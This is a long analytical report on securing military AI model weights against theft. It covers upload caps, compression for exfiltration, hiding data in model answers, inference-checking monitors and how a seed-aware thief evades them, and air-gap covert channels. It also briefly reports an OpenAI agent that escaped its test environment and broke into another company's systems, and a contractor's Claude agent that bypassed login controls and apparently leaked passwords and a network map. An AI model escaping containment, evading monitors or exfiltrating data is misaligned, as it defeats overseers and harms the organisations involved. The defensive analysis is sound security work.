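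A military model may have abilities that public models lack for a while if the armed forces get it before the public does, as Elbaum recommends. Suppose that the military gets a model h months before its public release, and that rivals match it T months after that release. A thief who steals it s months after the military gets it, and needs d months to put it to use, gains h + T − s − d months over a rival who waits. If T is nine months, s is three and d is one, the thief gains five months when the military has no head start and eleven when it has a head start of six months. These numbers are invented, but each extra month of head start adds a month to the thief's gain, so early access for the military makes its weights more valuable to steal.

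Five months hardly matters for an ability such as summarising reports, but it could matter a great deal for finding flaws in software. The side that gains that ability first can repair its own systems and break into the other side's, and an intruder may keep that access long after the lead is gone. In its June letter, Anthropic warned that Alibaba's campaign would help Chinese companies reach the level of Mythos Preview in cyber operations sooner. Anthropic also says that Zhipu, the company the agencies call Z.AI, distilled the cyber abilities of leading American models. The sceptics are right that rivals are eroding this lead by training on the models' outputs, but a country with such an ability would still rather have it for nine months than for four.

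An enemy that copies a model's abilities also doesn't learn how a particular system in the field fails. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a hacking group, apparently tied to Russian state espionage, that stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. The hackers took it apart over several days and recovered the product's architecture, parts list and dependence on certain suppliers. Although they used Claude throughout the operation, they still had to steal the kit to learn these details.

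Inputs that fool one model sometimes fool another, especially if one was trained on the other's outputs. An attacker could distil the commercial version, use the copy's weights to search for inputs that fool it, and hope that some also fool the military version. This is less reliable than using the military version's own weights.

Secrets in the training data are even harder for outsiders to copy. If engineers trained only the military version on classified documents, no amount of questioning the commercial version will reveal them. The sceptics' argument therefore applies to a model's general abilities and has little bearing on a separate defence model trained on intelligence.

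### How long a stolen model stays valuable

The sceptics' case depends heavily on the lag between closed and downloadable models, which researchers have measured mostly with public benchmarks. A better test would use secret questions about work an army wants done, such as planning supply routes or finding flaws in its own software. Testers would record when a closed model first reached a given score and when a downloadable model matched it on hardware a rival could obtain. The gap would show how long a thief could use a stolen model's abilities before anyone could download an equally good one for free.

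Nobody outside the companies can yet say how much distillation contributes. A developer could find out by training copies of the same base model on zero, one million, ten million and a hundred million answers from a frontier model, then measuring how much of the gap to that model each copy closes. American companies already distil their own models to make cheaper versions, so they could run this experiment fairly easily. The results would also show how much a 90% cut in harvested data would hurt a rival.

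Anthropic's new defences offer a test of how much Chinese companies depend on distillation. If it is the core of Chinese development, as the agencies say, Chinese models trained after October 2026 should fall further behind, provided that other American developers also tighten their defences. If the lag stays the same, the Chinese companies were probably relying more on their own research or on leaked ideas.

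How long a model's weaknesses last would need to be measured separately. Testers could use a model's weights to find a few thousand inputs that fool it, then try those inputs on the military version and each later release. If nine in ten stopped working after one update, that update would remove most of a stolen model's value for finding inputs that fool the military's model. If most still worked two or three versions later, replacing the model would not protect an army from them. The Pentagon would also need to know how quickly it can install a replacement, and it had not finished replacing Claude after six months.

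## Whether stolen weights can leave through a restricted connection

An army that needs months to replace a compromised model has good reason to slow the theft. A full air gap would leave a remote thief no way to send the weights out, but it is impractical where thousands of people need the model's answers at their own desks. The alternative is to let answers leave the machines that hold the weights, but limit the rate at which data can leave. A page of text takes up about three kilobytes and a frontier model's weights can take up two terabytes, so a connection that delivers answers quickly enough may still be far too slow for stealing the weights.

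Greenblatt set out this idea in 2024 in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a post on the Alignment Forum. The main attraction of an upload limit is that even an intruder who controls every program on the inference servers can't send out more than the connection carries.

### Caps in hardware

In the draft SL5 standard, hardware enforces the cap on data leaving each weight enclave, so an intruder can't raise it by taking over the software. Thiergart and colleagues leave each organisation to choose a figure that suits the size of its model and the attackers it expects. They note that the cap relies on the weights being much larger than the answers that have to leave. Where that isn't true, the organisation needs other controls.

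To keep answers small, an organisation can put systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave, or delete the model's step-by-step reasoning and send only the conclusion. It can also have the frontier model write a short plan for a weaker model outside the enclave to carry out. Thiergart and colleagues also call for regular tests in which staff try to get data out.

At least one developer, Anthropic, already limits outgoing data. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) described the company's controls as preliminary and more experimental than its other security measures. One early benefit was that staff had to find out what data was leaving their systems and why. Anthropic expected to tighten the limits until it would be very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed, and thought it might eventually have to move the weights to air-gapped networks. The controls were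 meant to meet a security standard that did not cover state hackers who specifically target the company, and those are the attackers that matter most to an army.

### Calculating how long a theft takes

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, give a simple formula for the time a thief needs. They assume that the thief has already broken into a commercial inference server and can read the weights, but can't carry anything out of the building. The defender inspects outgoing traffic, so the thief has to hide the stolen data inside normal-looking answers to accounts that the thief controls. The theft then takes T days:

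T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

- M is the size of the model in bits.
- c is the fraction of that size left after compression, so 16-fold compression means c = 1/16.
- E is the number of bits the service sends to each user per day.
- N is the number of accounts the thief controls.
- s is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data.

If the defender has a fixed chance p of noticing the theft on any given day, the thief succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T.

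Brown and colleagues chose values to represent an attack on GPT-4. They assume 1.8 trillion weights at 16 bits each, up to 200,000 accounts out of 100 million daily users, and a hidden share of up to one tenth. With the highest values for N and s, the formula gives these times:

| What each user receives per day | Time to steal the original | Time after 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
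| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The kind of output matters even more than compression. A system that produces video outputs so much data that a thief could hide a whole model in it within hours. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the language model on separate servers from the programs that make images or speech. The language model would then send only text, and the large files would come from machines that don't hold its weights.

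The thief's chance of success depends heavily on p, the daily chance of detection, which Brown and colleagues set at 0.1%. At that value, compression raises the chance of success through the text-only service from about 0.25% to 83%. But it also means the defender would take almost three years on average to notice the theft. If p were 1%, a thief with the compressed copy would succeed only about 15% of the time. Nobody knows the real value, and it would probably rise if the thief sent data faster. The formula leaves out this effect, as well as the computing needed to compress the weights on the victim's own servers, which might itself alert someone.

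### How far weights can shrink

Developers often store weights less precisely so that a model runs on fewer chips. Rounding 16-bit numbers to 4 bits cuts the file to a quarter of its size. Compressing much further makes the model worse, and developers need the compressed version to answer questions quickly and well. A thief can compress the weights further because the stolen file doesn't have to work until the thief has repaired it.

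Brown and colleagues tested how much this freedom is worth. They replaced small groups of weights with the nearest entries in a shared table, rebuilt a full-size model from the result, and retrained it on ordinary text to repair the damage. They then measured its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%:

| Model | Bits kept per weight | Reduction from 16 bits | MMLU accuracy |
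|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | None | 56.5% |
| | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5% |
| | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9% |
| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | None | 70.5% |
| | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5% |
| | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2% |
| | 1.52 | 11-fold | 48.5% |

In the paper's main result, the smaller model lost only 1.6 percentage points when compressed to 1.15 bits per weight. The paper calls this 16-fold compression, though 16 divided by 1.15 is nearer 14. Retraining the compressed model took a billion tokens of text, roughly 0.01% of what the developer had used to train the original. A model that started from random weights and got the same retraining scored no better than guessing, so the compressed file must have preserved most of what the test measures.

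The model's perplexity on ordinary web text rose from about 27 to 40, a much larger loss than its MMLU score indicates. A thief who wanted the model for long pieces of work might find it noticeably worse than the original.

The larger model did worse. At about 1.5 bits per weight, it lost 22 points, roughly half its advantage over guessing. But Brown and colleagues retrained it on only 50 million tokens, a twentieth of what the smaller model got, so the results don't show whether larger models are harder to compress or just need more retraining.

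Brown and colleagues also suggest that Llama-3-70B, a model with 70 billion weights, might shrink 160-fold, to 0.1 bits per weight. They base this estimate on the average squared difference between the original and compressed weights, which stayed very low. They did not run the compressed model on any tasks because they lacked the computing resources.

A small squared error is weak evidence that the model would still work, because the error also looks small when the weights are small. Information theory also limits how accurately a small file can store the weights. If the weights were independent random numbers from a bell curve, even the best possible file at 0.1 bits per weight would leave 87% of the squared error that comes from replacing every weight with the average, compared with 20% at 1.15 bits. Real weights follow patterns that a compressor can use, but they would need to be extremely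 regular for 0.1 bits to be enough.

Other research on compression supports a middle position. *On the Expressive Power of Weight Quantization in Large Language Models* (2026) argues from theory that 1.58 bits per weight, enough for three possible values, is the limit. That limit applies to models whose weights stay compressed, so it doesn't rule out a smaller file that a thief expands and retrains. *BiSCo-LLM* (2026) says that compression to two bits or fewer remains much harder than to three or four. But *BTC-LLM* (2025) reports that its method works about as well at 0.8 bits as at 1.11. In *QMoE*, Frantar and Alistarh (2023) shrank an older model with 1.6 trillion weights 20-fold, from 3.2 terabytes to under 160 gigabytes, with a minor loss of accuracy.

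*Hardware-Native Joint Sparse-Quantization for Trillion-Scale Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) may offer the most relevant evidence for current models. It compares compressed versions of Kimi-K2.5, a very large Chinese open-weight model that its developer released at four bits per weight. A two-bit version kept 94% of the original's average score across six tests. Its MMLU accuracy fell from 89.5% to 84.4%, so it made about 50% more errors. Kimi is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts, called experts, for each word. Another version, with half of the experts removed and the rest left at four bits, kept 98% of the average score.

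Eight-fold compression from 16 bits therefore looks realistic for a model of frontier size. With retraining, 16-fold is plausible, while 160-fold is still a guess. A model already stored at four bits is a quarter of the 16-bit size, but a thief can't compress it as much further. The best figure to plan with is the number of bits per weight that a usable copy needs.

Heavy compression would probably also remove many of the secrets in a stolen defence model, though there is no way to tell which ones would survive. A file with one bit per weight can't hold all of the roughly 3.6 bits per weight that Morris and colleagues found a model can memorise. Retraining on public text can restore general abilities but not the contents of classified reports, which the thief doesn't have.

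### A worked example

Take a model with a trillion weights at 16 bits each, or 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. Suppose that an intruder can send raw data over the entire outgoing connection, with no need to hide it in answers. At one megabit (a million bits) per second, the theft takes 1.6 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 185 days. The table gives the times for smaller files and a slower connection:

| Bits kept per weight | File size | Time at 1 megabit per second | Time at 10 kilobits per second |
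|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 terabytes | 185 days | 51 years |
| 4 | 500 gigabytes | 46 days | 13 years |
| 1 (16-fold compression) | 125 gigabytes | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 0.1 (160-fold compression) | 12.5 gigabytes | 28 hours | 116 days |

At one megabit per second, a thief with a good compression method could copy the weights out before an ordinary investigation was under way. At 10 kilobits per second, the same theft would take about three years. By then an open-weight model would probably have matched the stolen model, and the army would have had plenty of time to replace it. The slower connection looks unsafe only if we assume the untested 160-fold compression figure.

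Even a cap of 10 kilobits per second does not protect small secrets. A 20-kilobyte list of a thousand agents' names would get through in 16 seconds.

Whether an army could work within such a cap depends on how much it uses the model. If each of GenAI.mil's roughly half a million near-daily users received ten pages of plain text a day, the platform would send out 1.4 megabits per second on average, and more in working hours. At the same rate, five thousand users of a classified model would need only 14 kilobits per second. Programs that query the model automatically could generate far more text than people read, so a network with many AI agents would need a much higher cap.

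Commercial suppliers are less able to limit uploads. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* thought it reasonably likely that a company's most capable model normally sends out about as much data as its weights contain. If so, a cap that protects the military copy well would protect the supplier's original much less well, unless the supplier kept separate servers for the public.

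### Shorter answers and tighter caps

Answers compress far better than weights, so the defender can use compression too. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues put the same small language model at both ends of a connection (*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, 2026). Both copies make the same predictions about the next word, so the sender only has to transmit enough to correct them. On a large set of real chatbot conversations, this reduced the text to 18% of its size without changing a word. Small adapters trained on particular subjects brought the figure down to 9%.

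An army could therefore lower its cap roughly tenfold without changing the answers anyone receives. But both copies have to calculate exactly the same probabilities, and slight numerical differences between computers can make the rest of a message unreadable.

Rinberg and colleagues also tried a much more drastic method, in which a weak model, Claude Haiku, answers a question and then sends a strong model, Claude Opus, ten yes-or-no questions about that answer. Only ten bits have to leave the strong model's servers, compared with thousands for a full answer. The researchers suggest that the most capable models could communicate only in this way, while a weaker model outside writes the text that users see.

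With a cap of one kilobit per second, the strong model could still help with more than eight million questions a day, while stealing even a copy compressed to one bit per weight would take over 30 years. But this help seems to make rather little difference. On school mathematics problems that Opus could solve and Haiku couldn't, Haiku solved 23% with ten answers from Opus and 19% by answering its own questions. On a very hard exam, the figures were 7.9% and 6.5%. Opus could also see the correct solution when it answered, which it couldn't in real use. Rinberg and colleagues tested only mathematics, science and programming questions with definite answers, so the method may not work for summarising intelligence or planning an operation.

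### Marking and changing the weights

If a thief gets the weights out, a watermark may help trace their source. Brown and colleagues hid a 128-bit code in one layer of a model by slightly changing a random selection of its weights. The code records when the owner made the copy and which server it was for. Adding it took a tenth of a second on one chip, so an army could easily give the copy at each site its own mark. They could still read the whole code after fine-tuning the model on 1.2 million tokens.

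They did not test whether a thief could remove the mark deliberately. Their test was also much gentler than their own method of theft, which compresses the weights drastically and then retrains them on about 800 times as much text. The mark might not survive that process. The owner also needs access to the stolen weights to read the mark, and a foreign intelligence service would be unlikely to publish them. Watermarks are probably most useful for tracing a leak by an insider or a copy that turns up for sale.

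Brown and colleagues also tried to make weights harder to compress. They fine-tuned a small model so that its weights followed fewer patterns, but this increased the compressed size by only 3% to 10%. In the worked example, a theft that took 12 days would take about 13.

A third defence changes the weights regularly without changing the model's answers. Part of a language model depends only on the product of two tables of numbers, A and B. The defender can multiply A by another table and B by that table's inverse, which leaves the product the same. Pieces that a thief copied before the change would then not fit with pieces copied after it. But a thief can use standard algebra to convert the pieces back to a common form. Brown and colleagues did this for one layer and had it working again after a few dozen steps of retraining. Restoring a whole model at once proved much harder, so the defence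 may still delay a thief.

### Checking answers against expected output

A thief who hides data in a model's answers has to change what the model would have written. The owner can detect this by repeating the calculation on a trusted machine. A language model chooses each token partly at random, but a starting number called a seed determines the random choices. If the owner records the seed, the trusted machine can work out which token the model should have chosen.

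The match is never perfect, because chips add numbers in different orders, and the small differences in the results sometimes change a close choice between two tokens. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) measured how much data a thief could hide within these harmless differences. Its checker scores each token by how likely an uncompromised server would be to produce it with that seed. A thief can hide nothing at a given position in an answer if the checker would accept only one token there, and at most one bit if it would accept two.

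On Qwen3-30B, the largest model tested, a thief who wanted to avoid detection could use less than 0.5% of the answers' capacity. A theft that would otherwise take one day would take more than 200 days. If the same limit applied in the worked example, the thief could send only about five kilobits per second over a one-megabit connection, and stealing the compressed copy would take over six years instead of 12 days.

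Checking takes fairly little compute. The trusted machine can process a finished answer in one pass, which is several times faster than writing it, and it only needs to check a random sample. It can also run on an almost completely isolated network. The false alarm rate is harder to judge, because Rinberg and colleagues give it as 1% in one place and 0.01% in another. With 500-token answers, the higher rate would mean about five false alarms per answer and the lower rate about one in every 20 answers.

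The checker works only if the intruder has not reached the trusted machine, can't alter the record of questions, answers and seeds, and can't predict which answers will be checked. It also doesn't detect data that leaves by another route, such as a separate network cable or the timing of messages. By itself, the checker only detects leaks. To stop them, the owner would have to hold back every answer until it passed the check, which would make users wait.

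### Detection that runs all the time

An alarm with even a small chance of going off by mistake on each answer it checks will eventually do so. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) describes a monitor designed to avoid this by combining weak evidence from many answers.

The monitor in effect bets that the server is leaking, starting with a stake of 1. After each answer, it multiplies the stake by 1 + λ(A − q). A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, q is a cautious estimate of how often harmless answers contain one, and λ is the size of the bet, which the monitor sets using earlier answers only. The alarm goes off if the stake reaches 200. If the server isn't leaking, the stake should not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 0.5%. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues add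 another 0.5% for the risk that q is too low, which gives a total false-alarm risk of 1%, however long the monitor runs.

Between 41% and 87% of harmless answers contained at least one mismatch, so counting mismatches would not be enough. The monitor takes into account how close the choice between tokens was, because a mismatch is harder to explain as a rounding difference when one token was far ahead.

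Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the monitor on four open models. Against a thief who did not know the seed, it raised the alarm in every trial, typically after 6 to 14 answers. A thief who knew the seed could confine the changes to places where harmless mismatches also occur, and was much harder to catch:

| Model | Hidden bits per token | Trials with an alarm within 250 answers |
|---|---|---|
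| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.018 | 46% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.010 | 6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.026 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.046 | 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.030 | 0% |

The two mixture-of-experts models, OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, produced several times more harmless mismatches per token than the other two models. Four models are too few to show that this design is the cause. If it is, the monitor would be weakest on many of the largest models, since Kimi and others use the same design.

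The leaks the monitor missed are very slow. At 0.03 bits per token, a copy of the model compressed to one bit per weight would need about 33 trillion tokens. Half a million people reading ten pages a day would take 27 years to receive that much text, and the thief would need to collect all of it. Leaking the 20 kilobytes of agents' names would take only about 11,000 answers of 500 tokens each. The monitor might catch such a leak over thousands of answers, but the trials stopped at 250.

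Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tried the 2025 checker as an alarm that goes off at the first token it rates as dangerous. It went off in nearly every harmless trial and missed every leak by the thief who didn't know the seed. This is a harsh test, because Rinberg and colleagues had left each operator to decide how to combine the scores, but it does show that an operator can't just switch the checker on and wait for an alarm.

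The new monitor's 1% guarantee depends on users asking the same mix of questions as during calibration, on the same model and equipment. These conditions would be hard to maintain in an army. When a crisis begins, thousands of people may ask about a different region in a different language, and the monitor could start raising false alarms when its operators have the least time to investigate them.

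### From small models to military networks

For the formula, the main difference between a classified network and the commercial service is the number of accounts, since a thief can't register 200,000 fake users on a classified network. If a foreign intelligence service took over 20 accounts that each received ten pages of text a day, and hid data in a tenth of that text, stealing the trillion-weight model would take about 5,700 years, even at one bit per weight. If those accounts ran AI agents that produced a thousand times as much text, it would still take almost six years.

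Hiding weights in written answers is therefore mostly a threat to commercial services. On a military network, the greater danger is an intruder who controls the servers or network equipment and can send raw data as fast as the cap allows. That data would only reach another machine on the classified network, and the thief would still have to get it out of that network.

To delay this intruder by at least a year, a cap must be no higher than the size of the smallest useful copy divided by the number of seconds in a year. For a trillion weights at one bit each, the limit is about 32 kilobits per second. That is enough to send ten pages of uncompressed text a day to around 11,000 people, if the system spreads the traffic evenly over the day. The limit would fall to 3.2 kilobits per second, or about 1,100 people, if 0.1 bits per weight were enough, and rise to 127 kilobits per second, or about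 46,000 people, if the thief needed four bits.

The experiments on small models can't show which of these limits is right, but a direct test would not be difficult. Researchers could compress an open-weight model of frontier size to four, two, one and 0.1 bits per weight, then retrain each version with several amounts of text. They should test the retrained versions on long military tasks, because multiple-choice scores may hide much of the damage from compression. They should also record how much computing power the retraining took, since a rival short of chips might not have enough for it.

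The Pentagon could test the cap on a copy of one of its classified systems. It would replace the weights with a file of random data the same size as the smallest useful copy of them, let ordinary users work for a few weeks, and set the cap just above what they need at busy times. Testers with full control of the servers would then try to get the file out without the knowledge of the people who monitor the network. If the testers could move only a few per cent of the file before someone noticed, the cap would be low enough.

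## Whether air gaps hold against insiders, suppliers and AI attackers

An air gap removes the outside connection that a thief could still use, more slowly, under a cap on outgoing data. Governments have run weapons laboratories, nuclear plants and intelligence systems without outside connections for decades, and some of those sites have had publicly known security failures. None involved the weights of an AI model. Several of the methods used would also work for stealing weights, though the size of the file makes some of them much harder.

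### What an air gap removes

An air gap removes remote access, so a hacker abroad can't scan the machines for flaws, try stolen passwords on them or send new instructions to malicious code already inside.

People, equipment and signals still cross an air gap. Staff walk in and out, and couriers bring updates, documents and new versions of the model on drives. Outside companies built the chips and wrote the software, and every running computer gives off heat, sound, light and radio waves. A thief has to cross the gap twice, to get code or an accomplice in and then to get the data out, while a saboteur only has to get in.

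### Code carried in

In 2008 someone plugged an infected USB drive into an American military laptop at a base in the Middle East. William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, disclosed two years later in *Foreign Affairs* that a foreign intelligence service had put the code on the drive. The code spread unnoticed through classified and unclassified systems of Central Command, which runs American operations in the region. Lynn wrote that it could have passed data to foreign servers, but he did not say that it had. The Pentagon took more than a year to clean it up.

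The classified systems were separate from the internet, but they linked many bases, so one careless act at one base was enough to infect them. The lesson therefore applies more to large classified networks than to a single sealed room. The separation may still have limited the damage, because malicious code on the classified side had no direct route back to its makers.

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, reached a more isolated target, Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, which kept its control systems off the internet. The worm spread on USB drives and in the project files that engineers use to program industrial equipment, and its first known victims included Iranian firms that supplied such equipment. At Natanz it made centrifuges spin at damaging speeds, and outside analysts estimate that Iran had to replace about 1,000 of them. Journalists have attributed Stuxnet to the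 United States and Israel, neither of which has admitted it.

The builders couldn't reliably steer the worm once it was inside, so they had to write its instructions in advance, which took detailed knowledge of the plant. They also signed parts of the worm with keys stolen from two Taiwanese hardware companies, so that Windows accepted those parts as legitimate. The weight enclaves in the draft SL5 standard also depend on signatures. Anyone who stole the signing key could get a hostile program past the chips' checks, though the program would still have to reach the enclave.

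Stuxnet brought well under a megabyte into the plant and did its damage without taking any data out. Stealing a model's weights means moving something like a million times as much data out. So Stuxnet is strong evidence that a state could sabotage an isolated model or the machines that run it, but much weaker evidence that a state could steal one.

### Data carried out

Insiders have carried large amounts of secret data out of secure sites. In 2010, Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, used rewritable CDs labelled as music to copy hundreds of thousands of classified reports and diplomatic cables, which she gave to WikiLeaks. Harold Martin, an IT specialist at a defence contractor, took secret material home for about two decades. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) includes both among its examples of insiders, and notes that Martin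 kept papers and digital storage at home and in a car. Prosecutors estimated that the devices seized from Martin held 50 terabytes, compared with two for a model with a trillion weights, though it isn't clear how much of the 50 was secret.

The size of the weights used to be an obstacle to this kind of theft. Two terabytes would have filled about 2,900 of Manning's CDs, and in 2008 the largest desktop hard drives on sale held only 1.5 terabytes. A memory card the size of a fingernail can now hold the whole file and costs a few hundred dollars at most. A good card can write 100 megabytes per second, so copying takes about five and a half hours. A portable drive ten times as fast takes half an hour, or about two minutes if the copy is compressed to one bit per weight. RAND thought the size of the weights would make copying easier to notice, which remains true on a monitored network but helps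 less against someone standing at the machine.

Manning's job involved reading the kind of files that leaked, but a soldier can question a model without opening its weights. A large model also runs across many chips, often in several servers, and the owner can encrypt the stored copy, so a technician who steals one drive may get only an unreadable fragment.

The insiders who matter most are therefore the administrators who can read the complete model file. The closest parallel is Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor who used his administrator's access to collect documents far beyond what his job required.

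### Equipment and updates from suppliers

In 1984 the NSA X-rayed electric typewriters from the American embassy in Moscow and found Soviet bugs that recorded keystrokes and sent them out by radio. The agency eventually found 16, some of which had been working since 1976. The typewriters had no network connection, but the Soviets got round this air gap by tampering with the equipment, probably while it was in transit. A similar bug in an AI server could pick up passwords. It would be of little use for sending out weights, because it would be designed to keep up with a typist, who produces only a few dozen bits per second.

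A malicious software update can reach far more machines than a tampered device. In 2020 Russian hackers hid malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, an American company whose products manage computer networks. About 18,000 customers installed it, and the hackers then broke into nine federal agencies. An isolated site with the same product might well have installed the update too. But the hackers sent instructions to their code over the internet, which they couldn't have done across an air gap.

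A new model is unusually hard to inspect on delivery. Staff can check that the file matches what the developer signed, but they can't read through a trillion numbers and tell whether someone planted a backdoor during training. They can only test how the model behaves, and a model with a backdoor triggered by one rare phrase could pass thousands of tests. An air gap doesn't protect against this, because the backdoor arrives inside the model the army ordered.

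Suppliers also have their own suppliers. OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) lists the April incident in which outsiders reached Mythos through a contractor. An air gap around the weights would not by itself have stopped them from using the model. Controlling whose accounts could send it questions would have mattered more.

### Signals that leak from equipment

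Malicious code on an isolated computer can also send data without a cable or a drive. It varies something that a nearby device can measure, such as fan speed or the flicker of an indicator light, so that one level stands for 0 and another for 1. Someone has to get the code onto the machine first and place a receiver close enough to pick up the signal.

Researchers have measured how fast such signals can go. The experiment in *LED-it-GO* (2017) used the small light that flickers when a hard drive is working, and reached 4,000 bits per second. The paper also collects the best rates of earlier methods. The times below follow from those rates, with a model of a trillion weights compressed to one bit each:

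| Signal | Highest rate | 256-bit encryption key | 20-kilobyte list of names | Compressed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 8 bits per hour | 32 hours | 2.3 years | 14 million years |
| Fan noise | 900 bits per hour | 17 minutes | 7 days | 127,000 years |
| Hard-drive noise | 10,000 bits per hour | 92 seconds | 16 hours | 11,000 years |
| Keyboard lights | 150 bits per second | 1.7 seconds | 18 minutes | 211 years |
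| Hard-drive light | 4,000 bits per second | Under 0.1 seconds | 40 seconds | 8 years |
| Radio from a USB connection | 4,800 bits per second | Under 0.1 seconds | 33 seconds | 6.6 years |

These are the best results, and speeds in practice may be much lower. *xLED* (2017), which tested the lights on network routers, gives a range of 15 to 4,000 bits per second for the hard-drive light. The heat signal worked over 40 centimetres, the radio signals over roughly 5 to 10 metres and the sound signals over about 15 metres, and the lights need a clear line of sight.

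At these speeds nobody would try to steal a whole model from one machine. Encryption keys are a much better target, because a key can unlock a copy the thief already has. Suppose a spy has copied an encrypted drive while a courier was carrying it, or recorded the encrypted traffic between two sites. The spy can't use those terabytes of data without the key, which fan noise could transmit in about a quarter of an hour. The usual protection is to keep keys in a tamper-resistant module that never reveals them to the rest of the computer.

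A data centre has thousands of machines that could send data at once. If a thousand servers each sent 4,000 bits per second by blinking a light, they could send the compressed model in about three days. But the thief would need sensors that could see every light and tell the signals apart, which is hardly practical in a windowless room where nobody may bring a phone or camera.

Shielding also has limits. *ODINI* (2018) describes sending data by magnetic field from a computer inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves. *COVID-bit* (2022) advises in its title that people keep at least two metres from an air-gapped computer. Magnetic signals fade quickly with distance, so a site with shielded racks should also control the space around them, including adjoining rooms.

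### AI as an attacker

The most alarming public claim about AI and isolated networks comes from Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee. Warner told a hearing on 11 June 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours instead of weeks. Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reports that Warner attributed the information to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command, and that the NSA declined to comment.

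Nobody at the hearing had much chance to check the claim. The hearing, the Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026), was about innovation and affordability. Its four witnesses came from an industry association, two think tanks and the AI Now Institute, and none spoke for the NSA.

Later reports describe something less dramatic than a break-in. The NSA was itself reportedly using Mythos to look for weaknesses in its own networks, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*. Shashank Joshi, who had quoted Warner in *The Economist*, later wrote that it would be a mistake to take Warner's words literally and that the result surely depended on other tools and very particular conditions. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says* reports that an unnamed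 official confirmed Mythos had found flaws within hours, but said this did not mean it could exploit them in that time.

Some security specialists thought the threat was overstated. Jake Williams said a classified network exposes very little to attackers, because "you first have to get on the network to exploit anything". Adrian Sanabria had seen no evidence that Mythos could find significant flaws unless an expert directed it. IANS, a company that advises businesses on security, reported both views in *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026).

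Williams is right about the outer boundary, since no one has said publicly that the test showed Mythos crossing an air gap. Sanabria's point now looks weaker. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, had already called Mythos Preview "extremely autonomous" in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), and said it could write the code to exploit the flaws it found. Anthropic might be expected to praise its own model, but Nextgov's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026) reports an incident with another company's AI. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped the environment meant to contain it during a test and broke into another company's systems without being sent to attack it.

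More than 100 security experts and company leaders wrote to the government asking it to lift restrictions on Mythos models, which they said were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Many of them regularly used other models for security audits. If other models can do similar work, including some that anyone can download, an adversary can use them against an isolated site.

AI probably matters most after an attacker gets in. Suppose staff take two weeks on average to notice an intruder, and a human team needs six weeks to get from an ordinary terminal to the servers with the weights. Staff will usually notice the team before it reaches the weights. If AI cuts the six weeks to two days, the attackers will usually get there first, even though the air gap is as strong as before.

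AI could also make up for the lack of remote control. Stuxnet's builders had to learn about the plant in advance because they couldn't guide the worm once it was inside. An AI agent could study the network after arriving and adapt without outside orders. But it would need a lot of computing power, which it would have to take from the victim's machines, and someone might notice.

None of this makes it easier to carry the weights out. No attacker, however skilled, can send two terabytes over a connection that doesn't exist or copy them to a drive through a USB port that has been removed. AI therefore threatens an isolated system's secrets and reliability more than its weights, unless the attacker also has a person inside.

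Isolated sites update their software slowly, which becomes more dangerous when AI can find flaws quickly. Aaron Turner, another specialist IANS quoted, suggested isolating the systems that are hardest to update even from the rest of the classified network. That keeps an intruder on an ordinary terminal away from the oldest software.

### An AI agent on a Pentagon network

Users looking for shortcuts may be a more common danger than skilled attackers. On 29 October 2026 WIRED reported, citing unnamed sources, that a contractor at the consulting firm Accenture had connected a sensitive Pentagon system to a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. *Accenture contractor’s Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network* (Constantin, 2026), published by The Next Web, summarises WIRED's report.

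The contractor reportedly gave the agent login details so that it could write code and set up cloud servers. This gave it administrative access and let it bypass the normal login controls. It ran for two months and appears to have sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website that an American standards agency had flagged as high risk. WIRED's sources said Accenture did not at first report the incident, although contractors must report such incidents within 72 hours. Accenture says a thorough and independent investigation found the allegations to be without merit. The Pentagon would not comment.

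Several intelligence agencies used the system, which held controlled but unclassified information. It was on NIPRNet, which connects to the internet, so the incident was not a failure of an air gap. On an air-gapped network, the agent could not have reached Anthropic's servers or the outside website.

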